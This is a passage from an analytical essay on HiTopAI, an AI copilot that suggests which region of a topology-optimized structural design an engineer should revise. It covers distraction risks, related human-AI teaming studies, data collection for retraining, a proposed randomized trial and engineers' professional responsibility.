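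Physical load tests could persuade a sceptical engineer in a way that participation cannot, because they give the same evidence to every engineer, including those who had no part in the design. Jewett (2026) describes two optimization methods specifically for designing and building reinforced concrete, and tests that compare the resulting beams with conventional ones. When the method takes construction into account, builders have less reason to alter the design later.

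### When the ellipse is in the wrong place

Ha and Carstensen were writing about engineers who chose regions unaided when they warned that a poor choice can make a design worse. A copilot could prevent some poor choices, but it could also cause others by drawing attention away from a more serious flaw.

Suppose the longest member of a draft is in tension, while a shorter, thinner one is in compression and close to buckling. HiTopAI's network isn't given the loads, so it is likely to mark the long member. The engineer may then spend the pause deciding how far to widen the ellipse and never look at the short member. Ha and Carstensen describe a related problem in conventional design, called fixation, in which designers who rely heavily on familiar principles become attached to one idea of what the design should be.

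Whether the copilot helps on balance depends on how good the engineer already is. Suppose a copilot marks the worst flaw in half of all drafts and makes a wrong suggestion in the rest, and engineers always accept a correct suggestion. An engineer who finds the worst flaw in 60% of drafts without help will do better with the copilot if they still find it in more than 20% of the drafts with wrong suggestions, which leaves a lot of room for distraction. An engineer who normally finds it in 90% of drafts must still find it in more than 80% of those cases, so a slight distraction is enough to cancel the benefit.

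This assumes that the copilot is as likely to be right on a hard draft as on an easy one. If it is right only when the flaw is obvious, the engineer would have found the flaw anyway, and no benefit offsets any distraction on the other drafts. The preprint gives some reason to worry, since the network scored best on designs with one clear longest member.

An experiment by Cagan and colleagues, which Saadi and Yang summarize, found a similar split between weaker and stronger designers. The researchers gave design teams an AI tool and then abruptly changed the problem. The tool improved the initial performance of weak teams, but strong teams did worse with it, mainly because it added mental load and they misinterpreted its suggestions. These results may not carry over to one engineer looking at one ellipse, because the study involved teams and a changing problem. They still suggest that a trial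 of HiTopAI should report results for beginners and experts separately, because an average could hide harm to the experts.

Saadi and Yang also describe work by Bansal and colleagues in which an update made an AI tool more accurate but disrupted users' understanding of when to rely on it, which could reduce the team's performance. HiTopAI's developers want to retrain their network on real choices. If retraining changes what the network marks, an engineer who has learned that the current version marks long members would need to know.

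In a more recent lab study by Saadi, 34 participants each completed two design tasks, one with a generative design tool and one without. Both tasks had measurable goals and goals that were a matter of judgment. Saadi concludes that such tools could help designers consider more of their objectives. This benefit is different from catching a hidden weakness, and a designer could easily get either one alone.

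The News International's *Can AI design jet engine?* (2026) describes an exercise in which 31 MIT undergraduates spent four weeks designing, building and firing small jet engines with AI as their main design partner. All of them used AI, so the exercise can't show how they would have done without it. Its great strength is that an engine has to run, so testing it may expose an error that looked plausible on a screen, but bridge designers rarely get such a quick and complete test.

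*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes an MIT model that identifies when an AI assistant is likely to make a team's decisions more or less accurate, and how to intervene. The model concerns decisions in general, so to apply it to HiTopAI, researchers would first need to know how often the ellipse is wrong and what engineers do when it is.

### Finding out what engineers would change

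HiTopAI's developers could replace the synthetic selections with real choices collected through Wang's online survey, a web application connected to the survey service Qualtrics. Wang found a fault in how the application stored data while analysing the 13 responses to the preliminary survey. Wang has since fixed it and considers the tool ready for wider use.

A sample of 13 can't establish how much engineers agree. Even if all 13 people had marked the same region, a fifth of engineers might choose a different one. If they did, about 1 in 18 samples of 13 would still be unanimous. The group also mixed professionals with students, who may pick the same region because it catches the eye rather than because it is the weakest.

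Collecting enough choices to replace the synthetic data would take a lot of work. If the training set contains about 12,800 different designs and each engineer marks 20, the team would need 640 engineers to mark every design once. It could probably manage with far fewer by adjusting the existing network.

The developers should collect these choices before showing people the copilot's ellipse. Otherwise, an engineer who accepts the ellipse out of convenience will add the network's own output to the training examples, and retraining will reinforce what the network already does. Wang's survey avoids this because people respond to a design without help from HiTopAI.

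The network would learn only where engineers look, even from a perfect record of their choices. To learn which choices are worth copying, the team would have to rerun each design with the engineer's change and calculate its compliance, peak stress and buckling load. At about six minutes per rerun, 1,000 choices would take one computer around 100 hours, or less than a week.

### A trial with three groups

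Ha and colleagues propose that future user studies compare design time, mechanical performance, manufacturability and satisfaction. Those studies should also count the flaws engineers miss, since a tool that is fast and satisfying to use could still leave a structure with a dangerous weakness.

The trial could randomly assign engineers to plain topology optimization, HiTop or HiTopAI. All three groups would work on the same problems, with the same amount of material and the same time limit. The first group would see only finished designs, but could change the set-up and rerun the optimization or edit the result by hand, as engineers do now. The HiTop group would mark regions without help, and the HiTopAI group would start from the copilot's ellipse. Comparing the first group with the HiTop group would show the effect of involving the engineer partway through, and comparing the HiTop and HiTopAI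 groups would show what the copilot adds.

In some of the problems, the ellipse should cover the most serious weakness, and in others it should cover a harmless member. A few should require no changes, to test whether engineers will leave a good design alone when the software always suggests a change.

At the end of each problem, the engineers would list any remaining weaknesses and estimate the chance that the design meets its requirements. People outside the development team would then analyse the design for stiffness, stress and buckling. Any flaw in the design that isn't on the engineer's list would count as missed. These measurements would distinguish between the things MIT might mean by trust.

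| Possible meaning of "more trust" | Measurement | Result that would favour HiTopAI |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers feel more in control | Ratings after each problem | Higher ratings than with plain optimization |
| Engineers judge designs more accurately | Estimated chance of success, compared with the independent analysis | High confidence in designs that pass and low confidence in those that fail |
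| Structures are safer | Buckling load, peak stress, compliance and missed flaws | Fewer missed flaws, without a large loss of stiffness |

If HiTopAI's users were on average 90% confident that their designs would pass, but only 70% did, the tool would have increased trust by making them overconfident. The trial must also report compliance alongside buckling load, to show how much stiffness the engineers gave up for any gain in stability.

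A trial of this kind would need more people than the studies so far. Suppose engineers miss the worst flaw half the time with one method and 30% of the time with another. If each engineer worked on one problem, the trial would need about 90 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each worked on eight, it would need about 27 per group, or roughly 80 in total, assuming a fifth of the variation in results comes from differences between engineers. Smith found 38 structural engineers willing to complete a survey, so recruiting 80 for half a day of work would be difficult but not unrealistic. The trial would need little computing time, since eight sessions as long as the one for the bracket take 46 minutes.

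A fourth group could test most directly whether being asked makes engineers trust the design. Its members would mark regions just as the HiTop group does, but the software would ignore their input and show them the plain optimized design. The researchers would tell them about this afterwards. If these engineers trusted the design as much as the HiTop group did, the added trust would come from having been asked, not from any improvement in the structure.

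### Who answers for the building

For most buildings in the United States, a licensed engineer has to seal the structural drawings and take professional responsibility for them. An engineer who accepts an ellipse from a copilot keeps that responsibility and still has to check the final structure against every load that the building code requires. HiTopAI's bracket was designed for a single load, whereas a building must withstand combinations of its own weight, its occupants, wind, snow and sometimes earthquakes.

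In *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, Prevatt (2026) argues that AI can extend what engineers can analyse, but that "the formation and preservation of professional engineering judgment remain human responsibilities". Prevatt is a licensed engineer and a professor at the University of Florida. The article is a personal view based partly on informal discussions with senior engineers, not the position of a professional body.

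Prevatt's main concern is how young engineers will acquire judgment. In this account, they learn by following a project from the first calculations to the finished structure and seeing what goes wrong when real conditions differ from their assumptions. If firms divide the work into small tasks and automate many of them, engineers may understand less and less, and nobody would notice on a single project because it could still meet its requirements.

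HiTopAI could add to this problem, because junior engineers can learn from deciding which part of a draft looks weak. But it could also help, because a rerun shows the effect of a decision within minutes. Prevatt would probably find that feedback too narrow, since it comes from a stiffness calculation rather than years of watching structures age and fail.

HiTopAI would teach engineers better if it asked them to mark a region themselves before displaying its own suggestion. The change is simple, and marking a region would take only a few seconds. Engineers would have to look at the whole draft first, and when their region differed from the software's, they would have a reason to check both. The developers would also get a record of the region each engineer chose before seeing the ellipse, which they still need to train the network.
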